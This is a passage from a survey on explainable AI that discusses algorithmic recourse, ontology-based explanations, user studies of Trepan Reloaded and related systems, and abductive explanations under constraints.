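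For neural networks, though, the guarantee also required the applicant to keep about 21 other features unchanged on average, which few people could manage for a year. In 22% of cases the guarantee covered only a single point, and choosing the changed case better reduced this to 12%. The networks were also tiny, with at most 1,121 trainable parameters. The definition does not account for what people can change, so a program could prove that becoming younger would get an applicant the loan.

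### Advice that changes only the prediction

Critics of recourse object that advice can change a model's output without improving the person's real situation. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that uses a model to choose whom to interview for software engineering jobs. The model has learned that qualified applicants often have a master's degree or are very active on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A rejected applicant could take the degree and learn the skills, or could run a tool that posts automatic updates to GitHub every day without learning anything. The second option is far easier, so a search for the easiest change is likely to recommend it. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of borrowers who open dummy credit card accounts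 to raise their credit scores.

This can harm the person who follows the advice as well as the company. An applicant who wanted an interview and got one might call it the company's problem, but a borrower who obtains a loan they cannot repay may end up worse off than before. The advice can also stop working. If many applicants inflate their GitHub activity, it no longer indicates skill, and the company's next model may ignore it. Applicants who followed the advice but reapply after that change will be rejected again.

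König and colleagues compared three ways of choosing a recommendation, where t is the required probability of success:

| Method | What it minimises | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Cost of reaching a new input x′ | The model accepts x′ |
| Causal recourse | Cost of an action a | P(the model accepts the person after a) ≥ t |
| Improvement-focused recourse | Cost of an action a | P(the person is qualified after a) ≥ t |

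Causal recourse, which Karimi and colleagues proposed, does not solve the problem, because it is still designed to change the model's output. It can recommend changing GitHub activity, which is an effect of being qualified, not a cause. In König and colleagues' experiments, advice from the first two methods often became invalid after the model was refitted to data that included people who had followed the advice. Improvement-focused advice, which acts only on causes, stayed valid in a wide range of settings. Avasarala and colleagues likewise found, with linear models and credit data, that accounting for causal effects reduced the incentive to game the model.

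Retraining can invalidate advice even when nobody games the model. State and colleagues trained one decision tree on each half of a census dataset. For the same person, a capital gain of $5,100 would have changed the first tree's prediction, but the second tree required more than $5,119. REASONX can search for a case that works for both trees, but it cannot do this for a model that has not been trained yet.

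The objection therefore counts against recommending the easiest change that flips the model's decision, but it doesn't undermine the broader case for actionability. Improvement-focused recourse answers the objection, but it requires knowing what makes a person qualified as well as what makes the model accept them. König and colleagues' simpler version needs only a diagram of causes and effects, but its estimates for individuals are less accurate. Improvement also leads to acceptance only if the model's predictions reflect it, so *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) covers the design of the model as well as the advice.

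Even good advice on how to improve does not tell an applicant why the model rejected them. A qualified programmer whom the model rejected by mistake needs to know what it relied on so that they can contest the decision, rather than advice to get a master's degree they don't need. For that purpose, an explanation has to be faithful before it can be actionable.

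## The view that good explanations need symbolic knowledge

The program that advised a loan applicant to become five years younger lacked the fact that people cannot get younger. Some researchers see this as a general problem with explanations. Statistics computed on a model can show which inputs mattered, but understanding why an output makes sense also requires background knowledge that the data do not contain. These researchers want programs to store that knowledge as ontologies, knowledge graphs or rules, and use it to build explanations.

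### The argument

*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, by Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017), presents an early version of this view. They call a system comprehensible if it outputs symbols along with its result, so that users can work out an explanation for themselves. An image classifier might output "wheels" and "windscreen" next to the label "car". Users still have to know that cars have wheels and windscreens, and use that knowledge to explain the label. Doran and colleagues consider a system truly explainable only if a program does this reasoning for them.

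Confalonieri and Guizzardi base their argument on the difference between *how* and *why* a model reached its output. Most current methods describe how, for instance by scoring the model's features. People also want to know why, and answering that requires background knowledge about both the decision and the person receiving the explanation. If an explanation omits that knowledge, readers have to look for it elsewhere or risk drawing false conclusions. Confalonieri and Guizzardi conclude that explicit knowledge is essential to any explanation people can interpret.

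That conclusion is too strong. Loan applicants already know what income is, and the people who saw a simple points system in John-Mathews's experiment did well without an ontology. The argument is more convincing when readers lack the relevant knowledge. *Directions for Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) lists nine types of explanation, each with a question that a healthcare provider might ask. Running the model again can show whether it would recommend the same treatment for a patient at high risk of heart disease. But it won't help a doctor who asks "What is the biological basis for this recommendation?", because the answer is in the medical literature.

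In *On the Integration of Knowledge Graphs into Deep Learning Models*, Futia and Vetrò (2020) argue that most explanation methods suit only machine-learning experts. Specialists in biology, finance or law create the ontologies for their fields, so a biologist or lawyer can recognise the terms without knowing how a neural network works. Futia and Vetrò acknowledge that symbolic methods handle noisy or ambiguous data poorly, so they want to combine them with neural networks, not replace the networks.

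According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), a comprehensible system only has to output symbols that its users can reason with, so it can still be a black box inside. For example, the classifier that outputs "wheels" may have recognised the car by the road beneath it.

### Three roles for an ontology

Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe three ways ontologies can contribute to explanations. A later version of their paper, *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explanations for Neuro-symbolic AI*, adds the main difficulty with each.

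| Role | What the ontology provides | Desideratum it serves | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference modelling | A shared model of what an explanation contains | Suitability for the user's question, and accountability | Agreeing on the elements and their level of detail |
| Common-sense reasoning | Background facts and the conclusions that follow from them | Comprehensibility | Matching the model's data to concepts |
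| Knowledge refinement and complexity management | More detailed or more general descriptions of the same thing | Comprehensibility for a particular reader | Adapting existing techniques to explanations |

None of these roles directly addresses faithfulness. An ontology can make an explanation clearer or better suited to its reader, but something else has to ensure that the explanation accurately describes the model.

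In reference modelling, the ontology describes explanations themselves, including who asks for them and which methods produce them. Developers who share such an ontology can reuse each other's components and record where an explanation came from.

To do common-sense reasoning, a program links the model's features or internal units to concepts and then draws conclusions from those concepts. For example, if it links something to the concept of an event, it can infer that the thing unfolds in time and has at least one participant. Confalonieri and Guizzardi also place Trepan Reloaded under common-sense reasoning because it uses an ontology to choose the tests in its decision trees.

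Dragoni and Donadello, in *A Knowledge-based Strategy For XAI*, give a fuller example. Patients with a diet-related illness photograph their meals, and an image classifier identifies the dish and its ingredients. When a patient eats too many cold cuts, the program can draw on three sources for its message:

- Its own output shows that the patient has eaten five portions this week, when the limit is two.
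- Public ontologies contain the facts that cold cuts are high in animal fats and salt, and that eating too many can lead to cardiovascular disease.
- The patient's health record gives their age and shows that they have hypertension.

The program then suggests fresh fish instead. It can also send the clinician more medical detail and leave out private information that a reader isn't allowed to see.

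The classifier alone could not have produced this message, because it has no information about salt or heart disease. But the added facts only explain why the meal is unhealthy, not why the classifier identified the food in the photograph as cold cuts. A patient who had actually eaten smoked salmon would need to know why the classifier made that mistake.

### The heart-disease example

To illustrate the third role, Confalonieri and Guizzardi imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. The doctor's explanation mentions asymptomatic chest pain, an upsloping "peak segment" (part of the patient's heart trace) and a probability of 89%. The patient's version mentions only high blood pressure and a high risk. A program can get from the first to the second as follows:

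1. A local method such as LIME identifies the features that contributed most to the prediction, here the type of chest pain and the slope of the segment.
2. The program matches their values to the concepts Asymptomatic and Upsloping in the ontology.
3. The ontology defines HighBloodPressure as the combination of these two concepts, written Asymptomatic ⊓ Upsloping, where ⊓ means "and". The program replaces the pair with HighBloodPressure.
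4. The ontology also maps probabilities to descriptions, with 0 to 50% counting as low risk. The program replaces 89% with "high".
5. The program inserts the new terms into a sentence template.

If "high" replaces 89%, the description is less precise but still true. If everything above 50% counts as high, a patient at 51% will get the same description.

The change to "high blood pressure" is more serious. The ontology defines the two descriptions as equivalent, but patients will take "high blood pressure" to mean a high reading on a blood-pressure monitor, and someone with a normal reading could still meet the ontology's definition. If the model never used a blood-pressure reading, the explanation names something that played no part in the prediction. A patient who then lowers their blood pressure may find that the predicted risk stays the same.

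The ontology is only an illustration, and doctors do not define high blood pressure this way. But the program could not have detected the mistake, because it can only check whether a replacement follows from the definitions, and cannot check whether readers use the words in the same sense.

Even with correct definitions, a more general term can hide the detail that affected the prediction. In this ontology, Asymptomatic and TypicalAngina are both kinds of ChestPain, so a program could validly replace "asymptomatic chest pain" with "chest pain". If the model gives different predictions for the two kinds, the general version no longer identifies the value that made the difference.

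In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) state a condition for safe simplification when the system consists of written rules. In their example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. Flowers that live in water or mud need water. The program has to explain three flowers with spiky leaves, one living in water, one in mud and one in sand. It can merge "water" and "mud" into "water or mud" because the rules treat them alike. It can also drop "spiky" because all three flowers have spiky leaves.

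Let P be the rules, F the facts about one case, AS the solutions that follow from them, and m the simplification. The condition is that, for every case F in a chosen set,

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F)).

In words, simplifying the original conclusions must give the same result as applying the simplified rules to the simplified facts.

This guarantee covers only the chosen cases. The original rules still require spiky leaves, so someone who learned the shorter rule could misjudge a smooth-leaved flower. Developers can't check the condition in a black-box model by reading rules, but they can test it on examples. They could run the heart model on records that differ only in the type of chest pain, and use the general term only if the prediction stays the same.

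### The Explanation Ontology

The most developed example of reference modelling is the Explanation Ontology, which helps system designers choose an explanation to suit a user's question. The version in *Explanation Ontology* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2023) covers fifteen types of explanation. For each type, it records a definition, example questions and the components that the explanation needs. Five of them are:

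| The user wants to know | Type of explanation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Why the system chose A over B | Contrastive | The facts that led to A and those that would have led to B |
| What would happen with different inputs | Counterfactual | Another set of inputs and the resulting output |
| Where else the recommendation has applied | Case-based | A similar earlier case |
| Which studies support the recommendation | Scientific | Evidence from the literature |
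| What steps the system took | Trace-based | A record of those steps |

A designer enters the model's output, the method that produced it, the data and the user's question, and links them to an explanation. A reasoning program then classifies the explanation by checking these links against the conditions for each explanation type. Designers can also query the ontology before they build anything. If they expect users to ask for numerical evidence, the query returns the statistical explanation type and a kind of method that can produce it.

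Chari and colleagues applied the ontology to a public dataset of home-equity loan applications. A data scientist received general rules for credit approval, a loan officer saw representative customers, and a customer learned which factors supported approval and which would have changed the decision. Each explanation came from a different existing method, and the ontology recorded which explanation answered each person's question. *MetaExplainer* (2025) uses the ontology to automate more of this process, selecting a type of explanation, a method that can produce it and a template for the text.

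The ontology's conditions check that an explanation has the right components, but not that those components influenced the model. In another of Chari and colleagues' examples, a user asks a food-recommendation system why they should eat spiced cauliflower soup. The answer is that cauliflower is in season. The reasoning program found this fact in a knowledge graph after the recommender had run. It is a good reason to eat the soup, but it may have played no part in the recommendation.

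### The cost of building and mapping ontologies

Critics object that somebody has to write the ontology and connect the model to it. According to Confalonieri and Guizzardi, developers can write a new ontology for each dataset, which will suit the problem but may take too long, or map the features to an existing source such as DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. Programs can suggest the mappings, but people have to supervise and adjust them, and no standard procedure exists.

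Mapping a network's internal units to concepts is even harder. One method that Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe trains a separate small network for each concept. Each small network takes the activity of some of the main network's units as input and estimates how likely the concept is to be relevant. This can be inefficient because the main network has so many units and not every layer contains information about every concept.

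Dragoni and Donadello, who support the approach, say the most important challenge for such systems is the manual work of linking a model's output to concepts. Experts also have to choose the right level of detail. A program could explain that it recognised chopped bacon by its pink colour and cubic shape, but that would not help someone trying to improve their diet. In their own system, the experts' work on modelling the domain and its users was the main bottleneck in generating messages from templates.

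One reply is that developers can reuse much of this work. The Explanation Ontology contains 1,707 classes when loaded with the ontologies it imports, and its makers added only 135 of them. Reuse saves less work on mapping, because each new model has its own features.

Another reply is to build the ontology automatically. *OCCAM* (2026) does this through interventions on a black-box image classifier, changing an input and observing the effect on the output. In one test, a language model wrote reports on how the classifier recognised five kinds of object. Four other language models and a small group of people rated from 1 to 5 how well the images supported each report. Reports that used the ontology scored higher than all others, including those that used the same evidence without it. The researchers say the human ratings were only a check on the language models' judgements, not a formal user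 study.

This removes much of the manual work. The resulting ontology records how the classifier's outputs depend on visual concepts, which could help a developer understand the classifier. But it would not supply the kind of outside knowledge that explanations need according to the original argument, such as the biological basis of a treatment.

### Disagreement and readability

Experts may disagree about what an ontology should contain, as they already have with ontologies of explanation. An earlier ontology described every explanation by an event, a theory and a context. Chari and colleagues found that some types of explanation do not need all three, while others need more. A case-based explanation, for example, also needs an earlier case. Confalonieri and Guizzardi report that people have used explanation ontologies mainly in academic work, and that wider use will depend on standardisation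 and acceptance by industry.

They recommend that applications sharing knowledge build on a foundational ontology, which defines general notions such as part, event and cause. This can help two groups discover that they use a word differently, but it cannot settle which of them is right about heart disease. Written knowledge is also easier to dispute, which is a better reason to use it. A cardiologist could spot a mistake in the definition of HighBloodPressure by reading one line, but a similar mistake in a network's weights would be much harder to find.

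Readers may also need the ontology itself explained. Confalonieri and Guizzardi concede this and propose *ontological unpacking*, which identifies the things in the world that make the ontology's statements true. Unpacking "Ana is a borrower", for example, might reveal a loan agreement between Ana and a bank, with duties on both sides. This makes the meaning clearer but adds detail, so somebody then has to simplify the result. The work is still largely manual and requires domain experts.

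### Missing user tests

Much of the case for symbolic knowledge rests on examples rather than experiments. Confalonieri and Guizzardi themselves say that testing whether people understand explanations that use symbolic knowledge remains an open challenge. Chari and colleagues evaluated the Explanation Ontology by checking that it could answer a set of designers' questions and by asking two system designers from their own laboratory for comments. They did not test the resulting explanations on end users.

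Dragoni and Donadello ran a 49-day test with users. 92 people received messages about their diet with reasons and suggestions, while a control group of 28 were told only that they had broken a rule. The table shows how much the number of broken rules fell.

| How often the program checked the rule | Full messages | Short notices |
|---|---|---|
| After every meal | 76.63% | 50.00% |
| Daily | 62.18% | 41.98% |
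| Weekly | 40.12% | 6.68% |

The full messages may well have helped people change their diet, which is a form of actionability. But the researchers did not assign people to groups at random, and the messages differed in persuasive wording and suggestions as well as in background knowledge. The messages also explained why a diet was unhealthy, so the results do not show whether an ontology helps people understand a black-box model.

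Saribatur and colleagues tested understanding more directly. Participants studied examples of flowers, mushrooms and cacti with explanations, and then classified new ones without help. Merging details that the rules treated alike made people significantly more accurate, while removing irrelevant details made them significantly faster. The researchers could check that each simplification was safe because they had written the rules, whereas developers who explain a trained neural network have no such rules to check against.

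## Does symbolic knowledge make explanations easier to understand?

The most direct test of whether an ontology helps people understand a black-box model compared two kinds of surrogate tree for the same neural networks. Trepan grew one kind without background knowledge, and Trepan Reloaded grew the other using an ontology. People answered more questions correctly with the ontology trees and took less time. But the two kinds of tree also tested different features, so it is hard to say what caused the improvement.

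### How Trepan chooses a test

Trepan grows its tree by querying the network, and at each branching point it picks the test that best separates the applicants the network accepts from those it rejects. Its measure of separation is information gain, the drop in entropy that a test produces. Entropy measures how mixed a group is. For a group S, it is

H(S) = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of the group that the network puts in class c. With two classes, entropy is 0 when everyone is in the same class and 1 when the group is evenly divided. The information gain of a feature X is

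IG(X, S) = H(S) − Σ (|Sⱼ| / |S|) H(Sⱼ),

where Sⱼ is the part of the group that has the jth value of X.

Suppose the network accepts 100 of 200 applicants, so the entropy is 1. A test divides them into two groups of 100, and the network accepts 81 in one group and 19 in the other. Each group has an entropy of 0.70, so the gain is 0.30. Trepan chooses this test over any test with a lower gain, whether or not readers are familiar with the feature it uses.

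### How Trepan Reloaded uses the ontology

Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, changed this step so that the tree favours features tied to more general concepts. Their assumption was that people know general concepts better than specialised ones. The program gives each feature a value called information content, or IC:

IC(X) = 1 − log(subconcepts of X) / log(all subconcepts in the ontology).

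The subconcepts of X are the concepts that fall under it, counting X itself and the empty concept, which has no members. A general concept has many subconcepts and therefore a low IC. The program then replaces the information gain with

IG′(X, S) = (1 − IC(X)) × IG(X, S).

The small loan ontology that illustrates the method has 13 subconcepts in all.

| Concept | Subconcepts | IC | A gain of 0.30 becomes |
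|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | 12 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| LoanApplicant | 2 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

(The paper prints 0.04 for Entity, but the formula gives 0.03.) No useful tree would test whether an applicant is an entity, so the two concepts only show how far the weights can differ. The weights differ enough that a feature as general as Entity with a raw gain of 0.10 would be chosen over a feature as specific as LoanApplicant with a raw gain of 0.30.

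A high weight does not necessarily mean that readers know a concept well, because the weight depends on the number of subconcepts, and so on how much detail the ontology's makers included. In the illustration, Gender has four subconcepts (itself, Male, Female and the empty concept), so it keeps 54% of its gain. A concept with only the empty concept beneath it keeps 27%. If the makers had also listed "married" and "unmarried" under marital status, it would have had the same weight as gender.

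The psychological support for the assumption is also weaker than it looks. Confalonieri and colleagues cite experiments that Eleanor Rosch and others published in 1976, but those are known for showing that people most readily use concepts of intermediate generality, such as "chair", rather than more general ones, such as "furniture".

### The user study

In 2021, Confalonieri and colleagues reported a study with 63 volunteers. They had trained one network on loan applications and another on heart-disease records, and had written an ontology for each domain. From each network they extracted six trees: a small, a medium and a large one with each method. Small trees had up to 10 tests and large ones had 21 to 30. Of the volunteers, 34 worked with the loan trees and 29 with the heart trees. Nobody knew which trees came from the ontology. There were four tasks:

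- **Classification:** use the tree to classify a case described in a table.
- **Inspection:** decide whether a statement is true of the tree, for example that a woman's level of education can affect her result.
- **Comparison:** look at two trees of the same size and rate which is easier to understand.
- **Finding an action:** read that, say, a man with three children is not eligible for a loan, and name something he could do to become eligible, if there is anything.

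The table gives the results for the three tasks with right and wrong answers.

| Task | Correct, Trepan | Correct, Trepan Reloaded | Seconds, Trepan | Seconds, Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 87% | 94% | 43 | 24 |
| Inspection | 78% | 90% | 28 | 21 |
| Finding an action | 49% | 67% | 117 | 58 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. People also felt more confident with the ontology trees and rated them easier to understand (4.50 out of 5, against 4.06, after the classification task). In the comparison task, they preferred the ontology trees when the trees were small or medium-sized. For large trees, the preference was clear only in the loan domain. In a more detailed analysis of the last task, people answered faster in both domains but were more accurate only for loans.

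Fidelity fell only slightly, from 89.25% to 88.17% for the heart trees and from 92.75% to 92.64% for the loan trees. Accuracy on the real outcomes fell more, from 86.02% to 82.80% for heart disease and from 82.43% to 80.87% for loans, but fidelity matters more for a surrogate.

The ontology trees kept their advantage when Confalonieri and colleagues accounted for tree complexity in the statistical analysis, so smaller trees do not explain the result. They scored complexity from each tree's number of leaves and branches, and the ontology trees scored only slightly lower, at 3.46 against 3.56 for heart disease and 2.63 against 2.89 for loans.

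### Who took part, and how many trees they saw

The volunteers were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers. They did not know which trees were the ontology trees, so they could not have favoured them on purpose to help the study succeed. A bigger problem is that the volunteers were unusually well educated. Of the 63, 28 had a PhD and 47 already knew something about decision trees, so they do not represent loan applicants or patients, who may find any tree of 20 tests hard to use.

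The study also had only six pairs of trees, and its statistical analysis allowed for differences between people but not between individual trees. It therefore gives good evidence that people like these volunteers do better with these ontology trees, but much weaker evidence about the trees that Trepan Reloaded would grow from other networks or with other ontologies.

The 2021 paper extends the 2019 paper's analysis of the same user study and adds the comparison and action tasks, so it is not a replication. No other team appears to have repeated the study, but Confalonieri and colleagues published their data and analysis, so others could check the calculations.

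### Knowledge or a different choice of features?

Trepan Reloaded gives zero gain to any feature missing from the ontology, however well that feature separates the network's outputs. The loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so no loan tree grown with it could test either. Confalonieri and colleagues print two small loan trees. The ordinary tree tests credit history, while the ontology tree omits it and splits first on gender, because Gender counts as more general than being married or self-employed.

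This example fits poorly with the idea that the ontology replaces obscure features with familiar ones. Most adults who apply for loans know what a credit history is, but the ontology's makers had not included it. The algorithm also never rewrites a feature in more general words. It can only choose among the dataset's columns, so "gender" means the same to a reader of either tree.

Removing features can make a question easier even if the remaining features are no clearer. For example, a reader may have to judge the statement that a woman's education can affect her result. With an ordinary Trepan tree that tests education, the reader has to find the branches that women can reach and check whether any of them tests education. The ontology tree doesn't test education at all, so the reader can quickly reject the statement. The action task has a similar problem. What an applicant could change depends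 on which features the tree tests, so the task can be harder with one tree than with another.

Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the change of features and not from the knowledge in the ontology. This is an inference from the method and the printed trees, since the study did not separate the two explanations. The heart domain results are some evidence against it, because people were also more accurate in the classification and inspection tasks in that domain, and the paper does not report that the heart ontology left out anything so important. A fair test would add a third kind of tree, grown either with the same weights assigned to features at random or with the same features removed and no other use of the ontology. If readers did equally well with those trees, the ontology's ordering of concepts would not have contributed to the benefit.

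People who explain things leave out most of what they know, and choosing which features to mention can be a use of knowledge. But a person who leaves out credit history when explaining a loan decision should have a reason for thinking it unimportant, and here it was left out only because of a gap in the ontology.

### Grouping related features

Background knowledge can also organise an explanation without favouring general concepts. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) modifies Trepan for datasets with many related features. A test in either kind of tree can combine several conditions, for example by requiring at least two of three to hold. Ordinary Trepan can combine largely unrelated conditions, whereas a Concept Tree can combine only features from the same group, such as labour-market indicators.

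They tested Concept Tree on 134 monthly indicators of the US economy. The black box, a combination of 200 decision trees, predicted whether unemployment would fall. One version of Concept Tree used eight groups of features that economists had defined in the dataset's documentation. Another used no expert knowledge and grouped features with a correlation of at least 0.9. The table shows fidelity to the black box.

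| Conditions per test | Trepan | Expert groups | Correlation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74% | 65% | 71% |
| Up to three | 72% | 76% | 75% |
| Up to five | 71% | 73% | 71% |

The figures varied by 2 to 9 percentage points between rounds of testing, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Grouping did not clearly reduce fidelity when tests had several conditions, but it may have when each test had only one, which is where grouping can help least.

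Renard and colleagues say the grouped trees are much easier to interpret, but they rely on the judgement of economic experts rather than a test with users. Their example also leaves limited room for improvement, because eight of the nine features in the top three tests of the ordinary Trepan tree already concerned the labour market. The correlation groups automatically recovered part of the experts' classification, which suggests that some of the organisation readers need is already in the data.

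A 2026 experiment did test grouping on people. In their study of flowers, mushrooms and cacti, Saribatur and colleagues simplified explanations by merging details that the rules treat alike, removing irrelevant ones, or both. Their 99 participants, recruited online, studied two examples and classified six new cases in each of the three tasks. Chance assignment produced very unequal groups:

| Explanation | Participants | Accuracy compared with full explanations | Speed compared with full explanations |
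|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 19 | – | – |
| Details merged | 19 | Higher (p = 0.009) | No significant difference |
| Details removed | 15 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | 44 | Higher (p = 0.016) | Faster (p = 0.018) |

Merging seems to have helped accuracy, though the overall test across the four groups only just reached significance (p = 0.049). People whose explanations had details removed but not merged were not significantly faster, although the paper's summary credits removal with making people faster. That group had only 15 people, so the experiment could have missed a real effect. The simpler explanations did not significantly change people's confidence or how useful they found the explanations.

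The merged explanations used the phrase "water or mud" rather than a more general word such as "wet". Readers benefited from seeing that two values had the same effect, even though no ontology concept named what they had in common. That information came from the rules themselves, so the experiment supports simplifying explanations according to how the system behaves more than adding outside knowledge.

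The test also favoured simplification, because Saribatur and colleagues worked out which details were irrelevant from the same eight cases that people studied and classified in each task. None of those cases could therefore show that a simplification was misleading. If a bank removes a detail because it made no difference to past applicants, that detail may still matter for the next applicant.

### An ontology of diagnoses

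*Doctor XAI* (Panigutti, Perotti and Pedreschi, 2020) used an ontology to help a surrogate imitate its model more closely. The model, Doctor AI, predicts the diagnoses at a patient's next hospital visit from the diagnosis codes of past visits. The codes come from ICD-9, an international classification that arranges diseases from general to specific. For instance, all codes beginning with 276 stand for disorders of fluid and acid balance.

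To explain one prediction, Doctor XAI works through the following steps:

1. It finds real patients with similar histories. Two diagnoses count as similar if they share a specific category in ICD-9, so a broken wrist is closer to a broken hand than to food poisoning.
2. It makes artificial patients by deleting whole categories from these histories. If it picks code 276.4, it also deletes 276.1 and 276.2.
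3. It asks Doctor AI for a prediction for each artificial patient.
4. It trains a decision tree on the results and presents the path that the original patient follows as a rule.

Deleting codes by category keeps the number of variations manageable. A patient with seven different codes has 128 combinations of deletions if each code can be deleted separately, but only eight if the codes fall into three categories. Each deletion also corresponds to a question a doctor might ask, such as what the model would predict if the patient had no disorder of fluid balance.

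Panigutti and colleagues tested three versions on 1,000 intensive-care patients. The table shows the fidelity of the trees they trained on artificial patients, for each number of similar real patients the program started from.

| Use of the ontology | 10 patients | 30 patients | 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find similar patients and to alter them | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| To find similar patients only | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
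| None | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.78 |

The gain in fidelity came from deleting related diagnoses together. Using the ontology to find similar patients helped little by itself, and with 10 patients the fidelity was lower than without any ontology. Part of the gain may come from an easier test, because the researchers measured fidelity on artificial patients, and deleting whole categories of diagnoses produces fewer kinds of patient for the tree to imitate.

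The researchers counted the conditions in each rule but did not ask anyone to use the rules, so these results do not show that doctors understand the explanations better. The raw rules are hard to read. In one condition, for example, code 584.5 has the value 0.25 and the threshold is 0.12. A diagnosis scores 0.5 if it occurred at the last visit and 0.25 if it occurred at the one before, and the score halves again for each earlier visit. The condition therefore means that the patient had this diagnosis at least once in the last three visits. Panigutti and colleagues added the names of the diseases and a timeline to make their printed example comprehensible. The names come from ICD-9, so the ontology helps here, but in a much simpler way than in the algorithm.

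### Learned rules that help or harm

Trees and rules extracted from a network only approximate it. In inductive logic programming, a program instead learns logical rules from examples and background facts, so the rules are the model itself. Researchers can then test whether reading the rules improves people's own performance, as Michie's ultra-strong grade requires.

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Muggleton and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstration, in 2018, that reading rules learned by a program can improve people's understanding. Their task looked like a chemistry problem but had the same logical structure as the relation "grandparent". They asked 22 students to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 correct answers to seven questions about the relation. After reading the rules that a program had learned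 from the examples, they averaged 5.24. Practice was probably not the main reason, because another 21 students who read the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.33.

In an earlier experiment with 78 students, Muggleton and colleagues tested whether adding an intermediate concept makes rules easier to understand. For example, a definition of "great-grandparent" is much shorter if it can refer to "parent" instead of listing every combination of mothers and fathers. For this definition, the improvement in scores from the shorter version approached statistical significance under only one set of conditions (p = 0.09). Students who could give a set of rules its everyday name answered more questions correctly. This may be because people understand rules by connecting them to concepts they already have, but more able students may simply have been better at both tasks.

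The participants in these experiments had studied logic programming, so they could read rules that would mean little to most people. Ai and four co-authors later translated learned rules into text and pictures for a wider group. They disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands, so that players could not rely on their experience of it. Players chose moves in positions they could win in one, two or three moves. During training, half of them saw only which moves were right, while the others also saw explanations based on the learned rules.

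The main comparison had 29 people in each group, all with middling scores at the start:

| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No significant effect |
| Win in two moves | Better play (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Worse play (p = 0.005) |

The rule for winning in two moves is short. The player makes a move that creates two lines needing one more piece each and leaves the opponent with no such line. The rule for three moves contains the two-move rule and has seven clauses when written out in full. Ai and co-authors explain the pattern by a "cognitive window", meaning that a learned rule helps only if it is simple enough to learn and makes the task easier than working out the answer directly. The one-move rule is simple but saves no effort, since anyone can look for a winning move.

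They estimated the upper limit from the number of possible sets of rules a learner would have to search:

B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n),

where n is the number of clauses, m the number of clause patterns, p the number of basic concepts and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. The game has four patterns and two basic concepts, and each clause has at most two conditions. Two clauses then allow 1,024 possibilities, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion. Online participants seemed able to describe strategies of up to two clauses, and students up to four, so the three-move rule was beyond both.

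This fits the results but does not independently confirm the limits, because the researchers derived them from what people wrote in the same experiment. The explanations also had no consistent benefit or harm across three earlier trials, which used ordinary noughts and crosses with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers. A further trial of the island game had only nine students in the main comparison, seven with explanations and two without, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

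The three-move rule made people play worse even though it was correct and used only concepts that the researchers had introduced to every player. Adding symbolic knowledge to an explanation could still do similar harm, because an ontology can shorten a description but can also give the reader more definitions and conditions to learn.

One remedy is to teach concepts in order of increasing complexity. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) found that people understood more this way, and that machine-learned explanations helped them adopt better strategies. Wording also matters. Earlier systems turned learned rules into sentences with hand-written templates. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* used language models to write the explanations and compared them with short texts by experts and with learning from examples alone. The generated explanations were not yet good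 enough to teach people the strategy being tested, which was how to choose which examples to examine next.

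## Does background knowledge keep explanations true to the model?

Constraints can shorten abductive explanations by excluding impossible inputs, such as unmarried husbands. But an explanation can then be correct for every possible person and still include a feature the model never uses.

### Guarantees for possible inputs only

*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (Gorji and Rubin, 2021) gives the example of two drugs, A and B, that doctors never prescribe together. If a classifier's decision follows from "the patient takes A and does not take B", then "the patient takes A" is enough to explain it, because anyone who takes A does not take B.

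Yu and colleagues extended the idea to any classifier that a solver can reason about. Let φ be the constraints. As before, κ is the classifier, 𝔽 the set of inputs, v the input to explain and c its prediction. An abductive explanation under φ is a smallest set X of features such that

for every x in 𝔽: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, and x satisfies φ, then κ(x) = c.

A contrastive explanation under φ is a smallest set Y of features such that

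for some x in 𝔽: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y, x satisfies φ, and κ(x) ≠ c.

The constraints can make abductive explanations smaller and contrastive explanations larger. An abductive explanation has to hold for every permitted input, so features that were needed only because of impossible inputs can be dropped. A contrastive explanation needs one permitted input with a different prediction. If the nearest input with a different prediction is impossible, more features have to change to reach a possible one. Every contrastive explanation under constraints therefore contains one that holds without them.

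Some contrastive explanations have no larger counterpart and disappear. Suppose a classifier reports whether a + b + c is odd, where each is 0 or 1, and a always equals b. Changing a alone would change the answer but is impossible, and changing a and b together leaves the answer the same, so only c can change the prediction. Yu and colleagues found no such case in their experiments.

### An income prediction, step by step

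Yu and colleagues illustrate both effects with a small classifier of census records. It applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. A married person earns at least 50,000.
2. A man whose relationship entry is not "husband" earns less than 50,000.
3. Anyone else earns at least 50,000.

The prediction to explain is for a separated man whose relationship entry is "not in family". Rule 2 applies, so the classifier predicts less than 50,000. Without constraints, the only abductive explanation is {status, relationship, sex}, because changing any of the three could make another rule apply.

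If we add the constraint that a man who is not in a family is separated, his relationship and sex determine his marital status, so the explanation shrinks to {relationship, sex}.

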